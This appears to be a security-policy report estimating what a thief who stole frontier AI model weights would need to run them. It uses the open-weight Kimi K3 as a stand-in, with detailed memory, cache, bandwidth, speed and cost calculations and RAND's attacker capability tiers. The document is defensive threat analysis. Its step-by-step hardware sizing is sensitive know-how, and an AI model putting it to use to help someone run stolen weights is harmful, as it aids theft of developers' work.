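# The hardware, serving software and inference compute needed to run a stolen frontier AI model

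## What does a thief still need after copying a model's weights?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. What it can do depends mostly on its weights, or parameters, which are billions or even trillions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. After training, the weights are stored in files, and a thief who copies those files gets the result of the training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both were frontier models, meaning that they matched or exceeded the best models of their time.

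Someone still has to load the stolen weights onto suitable computers and run the model, which engineers call inference. RAND counted only two prerequisites for this. One is computing power, which it estimated to cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. The other is the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together.

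The price per token can be a misleading measure of a thief's costs, because it suits an operator who serves many users at once and spreads the cost of the machines over many tokens. A thief must first assemble a machine that can hold the entire model, whether it then writes ten tokens or ten billion. Analysts dispute how far this hardware requirement lowers the value of stolen weights. How much hardware the thief needs depends on what the machine does to answer a request.

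### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user types "Which river runs through Paris?" A small program, the tokenizer, cuts the sentence into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of 163,840 entries, according to SemiAnalysis' technical profile, *Kimi K3*. The model then replaces each token number with a vector, a list of values that the rest of the computation works on. In K3, each vector has 7,168 values.

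The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 93 in K3. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, every token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, so "river" and "Paris" both affect what follows the question mark. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately, and in large models it holds most of the weights. Nearly all the computation in both parts is multiplying vectors by large tables of weights.

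The whole question is available from the start, so the machine can run all its tokens through the layers in parallel. This stage is called prefill. The system stores intermediate results that the attention parts will need again, called keys and values, in the KV cache, which grows as the text gets longer.

At the end of the stack, the model turns the last token's vector into a score z for every entry in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

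p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of entry i, and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token, perhaps "The", and decode begins. "The" goes through all 93 layers, where the attention parts read the cache instead of reprocessing the question, and the model outputs the next token. The loop repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The tokenizer then turns the numbers back into words.

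Within one answer, ordinary decoding cannot run in parallel as prefill does, because each token depends on the one before. Even a short answer can take a long time because K3 always writes out its reasoning before it replies. A one-sentence answer about the Seine may require hundreds of passes through the layers.

### Why most of the model sits idle at any moment

Many large models, including K3, are mixture-of-experts models. In these models, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many sub-networks called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them.

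Take a toy model with one layer, four experts of 10 million weights each, and 5 million other weights that every token uses. A small component, the router, gives each expert a score for the current token: 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, say. If the design calls for two experts per token, the second and fourth do the work and the others do nothing. The router rescales the two winning scores so that they add up to one, and the layer's output for a token vector x is

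y = (2/3) · E₂(x) + (1/3) · E₄(x)

where E₂ and E₄ stand for the two experts. The model has 45 million weights in total, but this token used 25 million. Those figures are the total and active parameters.

The next token may be routed to the first and third experts, but the choice isn't known until the router has scored that token. All 45 million weights therefore have to stay in fast memory, so the total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters. Each weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the toy model does about 50 million operations per token, compared with 90 million if it used every weight.

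K3 works on the same principle at a far larger scale. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. In every layer but one, each token goes through 16 of 896 experts, plus two shared experts that handle all tokens. The model can work with up to 1,048,576 tokens at once (its context window), or nearly 800,000 English words. It also takes in images and video. Moonshot opened K3 to customers on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27.

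By the same rule of thumb, K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used all its parameters. This reduces the arithmetic 27-fold but not the memory required. If the router selected experts evenly and independently for each token, the chance that a given expert in a given layer remained unused after 200 tokens would be (1 − 16/896)²⁰⁰, or under 3 percent. Real text uses some experts more than others, but a paragraph or two still uses a large part of the model.

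### What has to surround the weights

Besides the weights themselves, a running model needs:

- Accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as data-centre GPUs. Ordinary processors can do the same sums, much more slowly.
- Memory for the weights, the KV cache and some working space. K3's weights fill well over a terabyte, several times what one accelerator holds.
- Interconnect, the links between accelerators. Once a model spans several chips, they have to exchange intermediate results again and again for every token.
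- Serving software, which loads the weights, divides them among the chips, manages the cache and groups users' requests into batches. For K3, Moonshot recommends three such programs: vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed.
- The tokenizer and a configuration file. Both are tiny.
- Electricity and cooling. A server with eight current accelerators draws ten kilowatts or more under load.

The configuration file records the architecture, RAND's second prerequisite. K3's file gives the number of layers, the kind of attention each one uses, the number of experts each token goes through, and the format of the stored weights. RAND considered this information harder to protect than the weights. It is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the company, and many more employees need to know it.

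A thief who missed the file could recover part of its contents from the weights. RAND noted that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) added that weights can also reveal some of the inventions that went into a model. The dimensions of K3's tables would show that a layer has 896 experts, but not that a token should go through 16 of them, nor the two constants (4.0 and 25.0) in the formula that K3 applies inside its feed-forward parts. The thief would have to guess such values and check whether the output made sense. Conventions of use matter too. Moonshot trained K3 to receive its own earlier reasoning back with every new turn of a conversation, and the weight files don't show this.

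### Three levels of hardware, and who might have them

What a thief can run depends mainly on how many accelerators they have and how those are linked. The possibilities fall into three levels.

- A single server is one machine with up to two accelerators.
- A few nodes means one to four nodes. A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators and fast links among them, so this level runs from about 8 accelerators to 32.
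- A cluster has 64 or more tightly linked accelerators. This is the scale that Moonshot recommends for K3, as SemiAnalysis reports.

RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each category includes the abilities of those below it. The budgets in the report cover the theft but not the computers needed to run the model afterwards, so the last column of the table is an inference from the kinds of actor involved.

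| Category | People and time | Budget for the theft | Typical actors | Hardware they might have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | A single server at most |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | A single server |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A single server to a few nodes |
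| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | A few nodes, or a cluster belonging to the state |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A cluster |

A thief's ability to steal the weights is only loosely matched to the hardware they own, especially at OC3. A disgruntled researcher may be well placed to take the weights but own nothing better than a gaming computer, while an industrial spy may work for a company with its own data centre. Thieves can also rent computing power. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted that users can run models with published weights on a local machine or on computing power bought from a cloud service, and that both make their activity harder to monitor. The person who steals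 the weights also need not be the one who runs them. A hobbyist can sell the files to a government, and a thief who posts them online makes them available to people at all three levels.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model and run it?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of someone stealing a closed frontier model's weights and then using them. The nearest cases are leaks. RAND counted at least one, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. These leaks are little help in estimating the hardware needed today. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters, and K3 has about 43 times as many in total.

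Reported breaches at the leading companies have not exposed model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology, but apparently did not reach training data or algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code in a release of its coding tool, Claude Code, but not its models' weights, Fortune (2026) reported. The following month, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is possible without having the weights. Still, one commentator told Fortune (2026) that if a random online forum could get in, China already had.

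According to War on the Rocks (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI judged in April 2025 that Chinese intelligence capabilities probably already gave access to model weights and architectures. This estimate does not document a theft, but the lack of a documented theft is also weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that ran a stolen model for its own analysts would have no reason to disclose it, while a criminal group selling access to one would be much harder to miss. The public record is therefore better evidence about criminals than about states.

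In distillation, a company trains its own model on answers from another company's model. This produces a new model with its own weights and hardware needs, so it is not an example of running a stolen one. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation. MeriTalk reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and said they had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024.

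### Open-weight models as stand-ins

There is no known theft to study, and closed developers don't disclose their models' sizes, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who downloads K3 is in much the same position as a thief, because they have the files but still have to find machines to run them. Their measurements of memory, speed and cost also apply to a thief.

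The alternative is to guess, and guesses can be far off. In the days between K3's launch and the release of its weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true number.

K3 is also close enough to the frontier to be a fair comparison. According to the same article, it ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 57 points against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Results on single tests vary more. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete jobs through a command line, Moonshot AI lists K3 at 88.3, Fable 5 at 88.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. The comparison applies to the closed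 models of July 2026, not later ones.

A closed model with scores similar to K3's may be larger or smaller than K3. If Moonshot did learn from the outputs of US models, K3's size is an even poorer guide to theirs. A closed model's design may also differ. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, attention uses a fixed-size memory instead of a cache that grows with the text. In an earlier experimental Moonshot model, the same technique cut memory use by up to 75 percent on million-token inputs. A closed model without a similar technique would need more memory for long texts. Moonshot also trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in 4 bits each. A model of the same size that needed 16 bits per weight would take up roughly four times the space.

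K3 is also easier to run because its users can start from public software and Moonshot's instructions. A closed model may depend on programs that exist only inside the company that built it, and a thief who copied the weights but not those programs would have to write replacements.

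## How much memory does a frontier-sized model take?

Most of the memory goes to the weights, and their share is easy to work out. A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, needs

memory in bytes = N × b / 8

since a byte is eight bits. Sixteen bits per weight is the usual format during training. Operators often drop to 8 or 4 bits when they run the model, at some cost in accuracy. In the table, a terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

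| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 trillion | 1.4 TB | 0.7 TB | 0.35 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| 10 trillion | 20 TB | 10 TB | 5 TB |

Nvidia's B300, a data-centre accelerator, has 288 GB of memory, so a server with two of them has 576 GB. That is enough for the smallest model in the table at 4 bits. The trillion-parameter model may only barely fit, because real files are larger than the formula suggests. A 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, K3's trillion-parameter predecessor, takes about 70 GB on each of eight AMD chips, or 560 GB in total, according to wafer-ai's *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*. That would leave only about 16 GB free across two B300s.

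### Where K3's 1.56 terabytes come from

The formula gives 1.4 TB for K3 at 4 bits per weight. Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot published the model, lists the actual download as 1.56 TB. The difference has two causes.

The first is a set of scaling factors. Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few for weights that vary widely in size. K3's format therefore divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores an 8-bit scale for each group, and the software multiplies every weight in the group by that scale. This adds 0.25 bits per weight (8/32), for a total of 4.25 bits.

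The other is that only the routed experts, the ones the router chooses among, use this format. According to the configuration file that Moonshot AI published, each of them consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, and there are 896 experts in each of 92 layers:

- 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33.0 million weights per expert
- 33.0 million × 896 × 92 = 2.723 trillion weights
- 2.723 trillion × 4.25 / 8 = 1.446 TB

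A user who converted the files to another format, hudabey, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, also counted 2.72 trillion weights in the routed experts. Everything else stays at 16 bits:

| Part of K3 at 16 bits per weight | Memory |
|---|---|
| Attention | 72 GB |
| Shared experts | 24 GB |
| Routers, and the tables that lead into and out of the routed experts | 11 GB |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 5 GB |
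| Feed-forward part of the one layer without experts | 1.5 GB |
| Image encoder | 0.8 GB |

The attention figure comes from *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, by LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang. The others follow from the dimensions in the configuration file. Together, the figures come to 114 GB, which brings the total to 1.560 TB.

The sizes of the individual files also fit this breakdown. It predicts that a layer with experts and linear attention should take 17.0 GB, and a layer with experts and the other kind of attention 16.6 GB. The listing has a series of 17 GB files with a 16.6 GB file in every fourth place, which matches the order of K3's layers. The breakdown also gives the correct total of 104 billion active parameters, with 49 billion in the 16 experts that each token goes through in each layer and 55 billion in parts that every token uses.

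K3 therefore averages about 4.5 bits per weight. The 2 percent of its weights left at 16 bits take up 7 percent of its memory. Moonshot never released a more precise copy of K3.

### How many accelerators that means

The serving program vLLM needs some memory for its own working data, and some of each chip's memory has to stay free. The vLLM project's deployment recipe for Moonshot AI's model lets the program use 95 percent of each chip's memory. The last column below shows how much of that 95 percent remains after the weights are loaded evenly across the chips.

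| Hardware | Memory per chip | Total memory | Left per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300s (one node) | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 79 GB |
| 8 AMD MI355Xs (one node) | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 79 GB |
| 16 Nvidia B200s (two nodes) | 180 GB | 2,880 GB | 74 GB |
| 16 Nvidia H200s (two nodes) | 141 GB | 2,256 GB | 36 GB |

The smallest configuration that vLLM supports for Kimi K3 depends on the chip. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* lists eight B300s or eight MI355Xs as the easiest way to run the model, or a minimum of sixteen B200s. vLLM's recipe for the model adds another option, two H200 nodes joined by InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. The recipe lists the H200, B300 and MI355X as verified, but not the B200.

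The jump from eight chips to sixteen is needed because a single node of B200s (1,440 GB) or H200s (1,128 GB) has too little memory for the weights alone. Even two nodes of older H100s, at 80 GB per chip, would fall short. Six B300s could in theory hold the weights, with about 14 GB to spare on each, but the recipe starts at eight, the number in most such servers.

The recipe lists a minimum of 1,680 GB of memory, about 8 percent more than the size of the published files. The vLLM team estimated that number before Moonshot released the weights, and it is exactly 20 percent above the parameter count multiplied by 4 bits. Someone who knew only K3's parameter count and its 4-bit format could have planned the right machine before the release.

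The free memory on each chip depends on how the operator divides the model. The table assumes that each chip holds one eighth of everything, which leaves 79 GB free on a B300, about a quarter of its memory. Under another common arrangement, each chip handles the attention for its own set of users and needs all 72 GB of attention weights. The extra 63 GB would cut the free space to about 16 GB, which may explain vLLM's statement that K3 "can barely fit" in a single B300 server.

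So K3 needs one or two nodes, well within the "few nodes" level. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for speed and efficiency, not to fit the model in memory.

### How the cache grows with the text

The weights take up the same space however the model is used, but the KV cache depends on how many requests are running and how long they are. In ordinary attention, each layer has a number of "heads" that look back over the text in parallel. For every token, each head stores a key, which the software compares with later tokens to see how relevant this one is, and a value, the information to pass on if it is relevant. The cache therefore needs

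bytes per token = 2 × L × H × d × s

where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads with their own keys and values, d the length of each vector and s the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 covers the key and the value.

K3 has 93 layers, with 96 heads per layer and vectors of length 128. If it used ordinary attention throughout, at two bytes per number, each token would add 2 × 93 × 96 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 4.6 megabytes (MB), to the cache. A single text that filled its context window of 1,048,576 tokens would need 4.8 TB of cache, three times the size of the weights.

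Designers most often avoid this by letting groups of heads share keys and values. With 8 sets per layer instead of 96, the cache would shrink twelvefold, to 0.4 MB per token. K3 combines two other methods.

K3 uses compressed attention in 24 of its layers. For each token, each of these layers stores a single vector of 576 numbers, compared with 24,576 numbers for ordinary attention. The software can work out what all 96 heads need from that vector. At 2 bytes per number, the 24 layers together use 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token, in line with the roughly 27 kilobytes (KB) that LMSYS reports.

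The other 69 layers use linear attention, which gives K3 its fixed-size memory. Each of the 96 heads in a layer has a table of 128 by 128 numbers and updates it with every new token. At four bytes per number, the tables take 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 434 MB per request. Split across eight chips, this is 54 MB per chip, the figure LMSYS gives. A table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, so K3 keeps the 24 layers that can look up any earlier token.

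### One long session and a hundred short ones

Eight chips can share out the linear-attention tables, because each chip takes 12 of the 96 heads. They can't divide the compressed cache in the same way, since all the heads use the same vector. By default, every chip holds a full copy. The cache on each chip is therefore

27,648 bytes × total tokens + 54 MB × number of requests

The next table applies this to one session that fills the context window and to a hundred sessions of 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words) each. The first two rows show what the same sessions would need if K3 used a different kind of attention in all 93 layers.

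| Attention design | One session of 1,048,576 tokens | 100 sessions of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 599 GB per chip | 229 GB per chip |
| Compressed | 112 GB per chip | 43 GB per chip |
| K3's mixture | 29 GB per chip | 16 GB per chip |

Neither workload would fit on any of the machines above with ordinary attention. With K3's design, eight B300s can hold two full-length sessions at once, and the two H200 nodes can hold one.

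Linear attention saves less memory on short texts. In the hundred short sessions, the fixed 54 MB per request makes up a third of K3's cache. Actual memory use can be higher, because SGLang reserves at least four slots of that size for each running request so that it can save and restore earlier states. That would bring the hundred sessions to about 33 GB per chip, more than the million-token session needs, although they contain well under half as many tokens.

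Long sessions also take some extra memory. When a user asks a follow-up question about a long document, the system can avoid reprocessing the document only if it saved the linear-attention tables at a suitable point. SemiAnalysis, in its account of Moonshot AI's design, notes that the cache therefore grows with the text in practice. The growth is modest, since vLLM can save the tables roughly every 32,000 tokens, which adds 32 copies, or 1.7 GB per chip, over a full context window. A thief short of memory could skip the copies and have the system reprocess the text.

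Serving software can fit more text into the same memory. On Nvidia's B200 and B300 generation, vLLM's recipe stores the cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16, which halves the memory that grows with the text. SGLang can give each of the eight chips every eighth token instead of a full copy, which LMSYS says makes room for about 7.9 times as much text. A commercial provider with thousands of users needs such methods, but for a thief with a handful of users, the weights take up far more memory than the cache.

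### How large are the closed models?

Memory estimates start from a parameter count, which the leading US companies rarely publish. xAI is an exception. Elon Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Musk runs xAI, so his figure is better evidence than an outsider's estimate, though he was speaking to investors about a model still in training.

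For other companies, analysts have to infer model size from what customers can see. One approach uses prices and speeds, because a larger model costs more to run and, on the same hardware, generates text more slowly. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. But prices and speeds also depend on the hardware, the number of users served together and the profit margin. For example, OpenAI doubled its price per token between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which could mean a larger model or just a higher margin.

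Another way to estimate a model's size is to test how many obscure facts it knows. Facts such as the founding year of a minor museum can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to store them in its weights, and a larger model has room for more. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 questions about such facts to 93 open-weight models of known size. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, and estimated that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

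The method's estimates depend heavily on how the answers are scored. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li's code also raised negative scores to zero, which raised small models' scores and so inflated the estimates for large ones. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, though the researchers warned against trusting that number too. Li replied that different scoring choices gave anything from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion.

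| Model | Estimated parameters | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 trillion | not given | Prices and speeds (Erdil) |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | none | Musk's statement |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion | Factual recall (Li, revised) |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion | Factual recall (Li, first version) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion | Factual recall (replication) |
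| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion | Factual recall (Li, revised) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | Factual recall (Li, revised) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion | Factual recall (Li, revised) |

Grok 4 is the only closed model here with both a disclosed size and an estimate, and Musk's figure falls within Li's range. But Li's revised method gives Claude Opus 4.8 only 236 billion parameters, a seventh of the figure for Opus 4.6. Li attributes this to the newer model declining questions more often, not to a smaller size. Estimates above about a trillion parameters also rest on very few open-weight models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion.

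The two approaches may also measure different things. A mixture-of-experts model's price and speed depend heavily on its active parameters, whereas Li found that factual recall follows the total parameter count more closely. This could partly explain why the first version of Li's paper put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, more than three times Erdil's figure.

A more cautious method estimates only a lower limit on a model's size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how well models predict the next word in passages from famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nearly every developer's training data includes these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size. Nikolić calibrated the test on 19 open-weight models that use all their weights for every token, then tried it on 16 mixture-of-experts models and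 got a valid lower limit for every one. A thief could use such a limit to rule out machines that are too small, but couldn't be certain that any remaining machine was big enough.

Li's range for Claude Fable 5 implies that it would need between three and 23 B300s if Anthropic stores the weights as compactly as Moonshot does, and up to 41 at 8 bits per weight. At the central estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters, the model would just fit in one eight-chip server at K3's average of 4.5 bits per weight, and would need two servers at 8 bits. Someone who has the files doesn't need these estimates, because the file size shows how much memory the weights require.

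## How fast will the model run, and why do the links between chips matter?

Eight B300s have enough memory to hold K3. Their speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and reads its own memory, and on how fast the chips exchange results. The bottleneck differs between prefill and decode, and it changes as more users share the machine.

### Why decode waits for memory

During decode, the chips have to read every weight that a token uses, then read the weights again for the next token, because the small, very fast memory next to the arithmetic units can hold only a tiny part of the model.

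For each token, K3 needs about 208 billion operations and 137 GB of reading (worked out below), or 1.5 operations per byte read. Nvidia rates the B300 at roughly 8 TB of reading per second and 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, so it can do about 300 operations per byte read. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time. The imbalance is even greater with 4-bit numbers, for which vLLM (2026) puts the B300's peak at about 15 quadrillion operations per second.

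Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, whereas memory bandwidth limits decode, because in prefill the chips can apply each weight to many tokens at once. Given a prompt of 8,192 tokens, eight B300s would read nearly all of K3's 1.56 TB of weights once, which takes about 24 milliseconds (ms). They would also perform 1.7 quadrillion operations, which takes at least 85 ms at the 16-bit rate. K3's experts can use faster number formats, but the arithmetic still takes longer than reading the weights.

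### The bandwidth ceiling

For a single user, the highest possible decode speed is

tokens per second = total memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

For K3, the bytes read per token are:

- about 55.5 billion parameters that every token uses, at 16 bits each: 111 GB
- 48.6 billion parameters in the 16 chosen experts of each layer, at 4.25 bits each: 26 GB

The total is 137 GB. Eight B300s read 64 TB per second between them, so the ceiling is about 467 tokens per second.

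The parts that K3 stores at 16 bits make up only 2 percent of its weights but 81 percent of the data read from memory. Compressing the experts further would therefore save a lot of memory but add very little single-user speed.

Long texts lower the ceiling because the chips also have to read the KV cache. Each chip reads 17 GB of weights per token. In a session that fills the context window, each chip by default also reads its own 29 GB copy of the cache, which lowers the ceiling to about 173 tokens per second.

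### What engineers have measured

The published single-user speeds were measured on GB300s, not B300s. A GB300 has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as a B300, but its servers hold four chips instead of eight, and a rack called the NVL72 joins 72 chips with Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. In vLLM's tests with a different model, a GB300 processed about 12 percent more tokens than a B300.

| Software | Chips | Bandwidth ceiling | Measured speed | With speculative decoding |
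|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, July 2026 | 8 GB300s | 467 | 111 | 331 |
| vLLM, July 2026 | 16 GB300s | 934 | 118 | 370 |
| SGLang, July 2026 | 8 GB300s | 467 | 112.5 | about 423 |
| vLLM, October 2026 | 16 GB300s | 934 | not reported | 842 |

All speeds are in tokens per second. The July figures come from vLLM and LMSYS. The SGLang team names the hardware behind its result in its walkthrough of Moonshot AI's model. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that Nvidia engineers achieved the October speed by rewriting much of the decode code.

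Without speculative decoding, eight chips reach only about a quarter of the ceiling. At 112.5 tokens per second, each token takes 8.9 ms, of which reading the weights should take 2.1 ms. LMSYS attributes the slowness to the large number of small operations per token and the time chips spend waiting for each other. The July results from vLLM fit that explanation. Going from eight chips to 16 doubled the bandwidth but raised the speed by only 6 percent.

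Even so, 111 tokens per second is over 80 English words per second, far faster than anyone reads. A lone user would notice the limit mainly when K3 reasons at length before answering, since 20,000 tokens of reasoning take three minutes at this speed.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast draft model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If the guesses are good, one pass yields several tokens.

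The standard checking rule leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged. Suppose the draft model proposed token x with probability q(x), and the large model gives it probability p(x). The software keeps the token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If the draft model gave "The" a probability of 0.8 and K3 gives it 0.6, the software keeps it three times out of four, which brings its probability to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as K3's. After a rejection, the software discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which K3 gives a higher probability than the draft model did.

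The draft model that the company Inferact trained for K3 proposes seven tokens at a time. vLLM reports that K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and other predictable text, compared with 2.6 in creative writing. The speeds of 331 and 370 tokens per second come from predictable text, so creative writing would be slower.

The measured threefold gain is surprisingly large for a mixture-of-experts model. A pass that checks eight positions could use about 120 experts per layer instead of 16, which would increase the data read from 137 GB to 305 GB. If reading were the bottleneck, 4.7 tokens per pass would make K3 only about 2.1 times as fast, unless neighbouring tokens shared many experts. The larger measured gain again suggests that most of the time is spent waiting, and that the extra positions add little to the wait.

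This technique helps most when a thief has only one user, because on a busy server, checking the guesses takes computing power that other users' tokens need. LMSYS found that in ordinary chat, K3 rejects about five of every eight positions it checks. With 256 requests running, skipping the least promising guesses raised total output by 68 percent. A thief also needs a draft model that matches the stolen one. Two groups trained and published one for K3.

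### Sharing each read among many users

When several users are waiting, the software can batch their requests by putting one token from each user into the same pass. The chips read each weight once and apply it to every token that needs it. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, the chips would read the same amount for 50 users as for one, apart from the cache.

Mixture-of-experts models get a smaller discount at first, because each added request calls on more experts. One token uses 1/56 of the experts in a layer. If the router chose evenly and independently, a pass with B tokens would read

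111 GB + 1,446 GB × (1 − (55/56)^B)

The next table gives the resulting ceilings on eight B300s, leaving out the cache and all the waiting.

| Users in the batch | Share of experts read | Read per pass | Read per token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 GB | 137 GB | 467 | 467 |
| 8 | 13% | 305 GB | 38 GB | 210 | 1,680 |
| 32 | 44% | 745 GB | 23 GB | 86 | 2,750 |
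| 64 | 68% | 1,101 GB | 17 GB | 58 | 3,720 |
| 256 | 99% | 1,543 GB | 6 GB | 41 | 10,600 |

With eight users, the chips read much less data per user than with one, because all eight share the 111 GB that every token needs. As the batch grows from eight to 64 users, it uses more experts, and each user's speed falls quickly. By 256 users, the chips are reading nearly the whole model on every pass, so further users add almost nothing to the amount read.

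A single server rarely gets that far, because it runs out of memory for the cache. In its account of Moonshot AI's design, SemiAnalysis describes testing this by replaying recorded sessions of a coding agent. The median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the median session had 65 turns. On one B300 node, total output stopped rising once more than eight sessions ran at once. The server had to discard cached text and process it again, and the share of input it could reuse fell below 10 percent, compared with a theoretical 95 percent.

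Better software raises this limit. On eight GB300s, SGLang's output collapsed at 16 agent sessions when every chip held a full copy of the cache. When the chips split the cache instead, LMSYS ran 48 sessions at a combined 541 tokens per second, or about 11 per session.

### Why large operators pay less per token

A machine costs the same per hour whether it serves one user or hundreds. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs a large cloud company $2.31 per hour to own, so eight cost $18.48. Serving one user at 111 tokens per second therefore costs about $46 per million tokens written. Speculative decoding at 331 tokens per second lowers this to about $15.50, close to the $15 that Moonshot AI charges its customers.

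An operator with many users pays far less per token. In the SGLang team's highest-throughput test of Moonshot AI's model, each chip processed 2,808 tokens per second, with eight tokens of input for every token of output. Even if the whole cost is assigned to the output, this is only about $2 per million output tokens, less than a twentieth of the lone user's cost without speculative decoding. The tradeoff is slower output, since each user got just 18.7 tokens per second.

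A fairer comparison holds each user's speed constant. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* compares a B300 node with a GB300 NVL72 rack this way, using the coding-agent sessions. Each of the three rows is for a different speed.

| Sessions on the B300 node | Cost per million tokens | Sessions on the GB300 rack | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 7 | $0.14 | about 171 | $0.036 |
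| about 4 | $0.19 | about 43 | $0.058 |
| about 1 | $0.30 | about 33 | $0.065 |

These costs are so low because they count input tokens too, and the server can take most of the input in such sessions from its cache. The ratios are more informative. The rack is three to five times cheaper per token, although its chips cost almost the same per hour.

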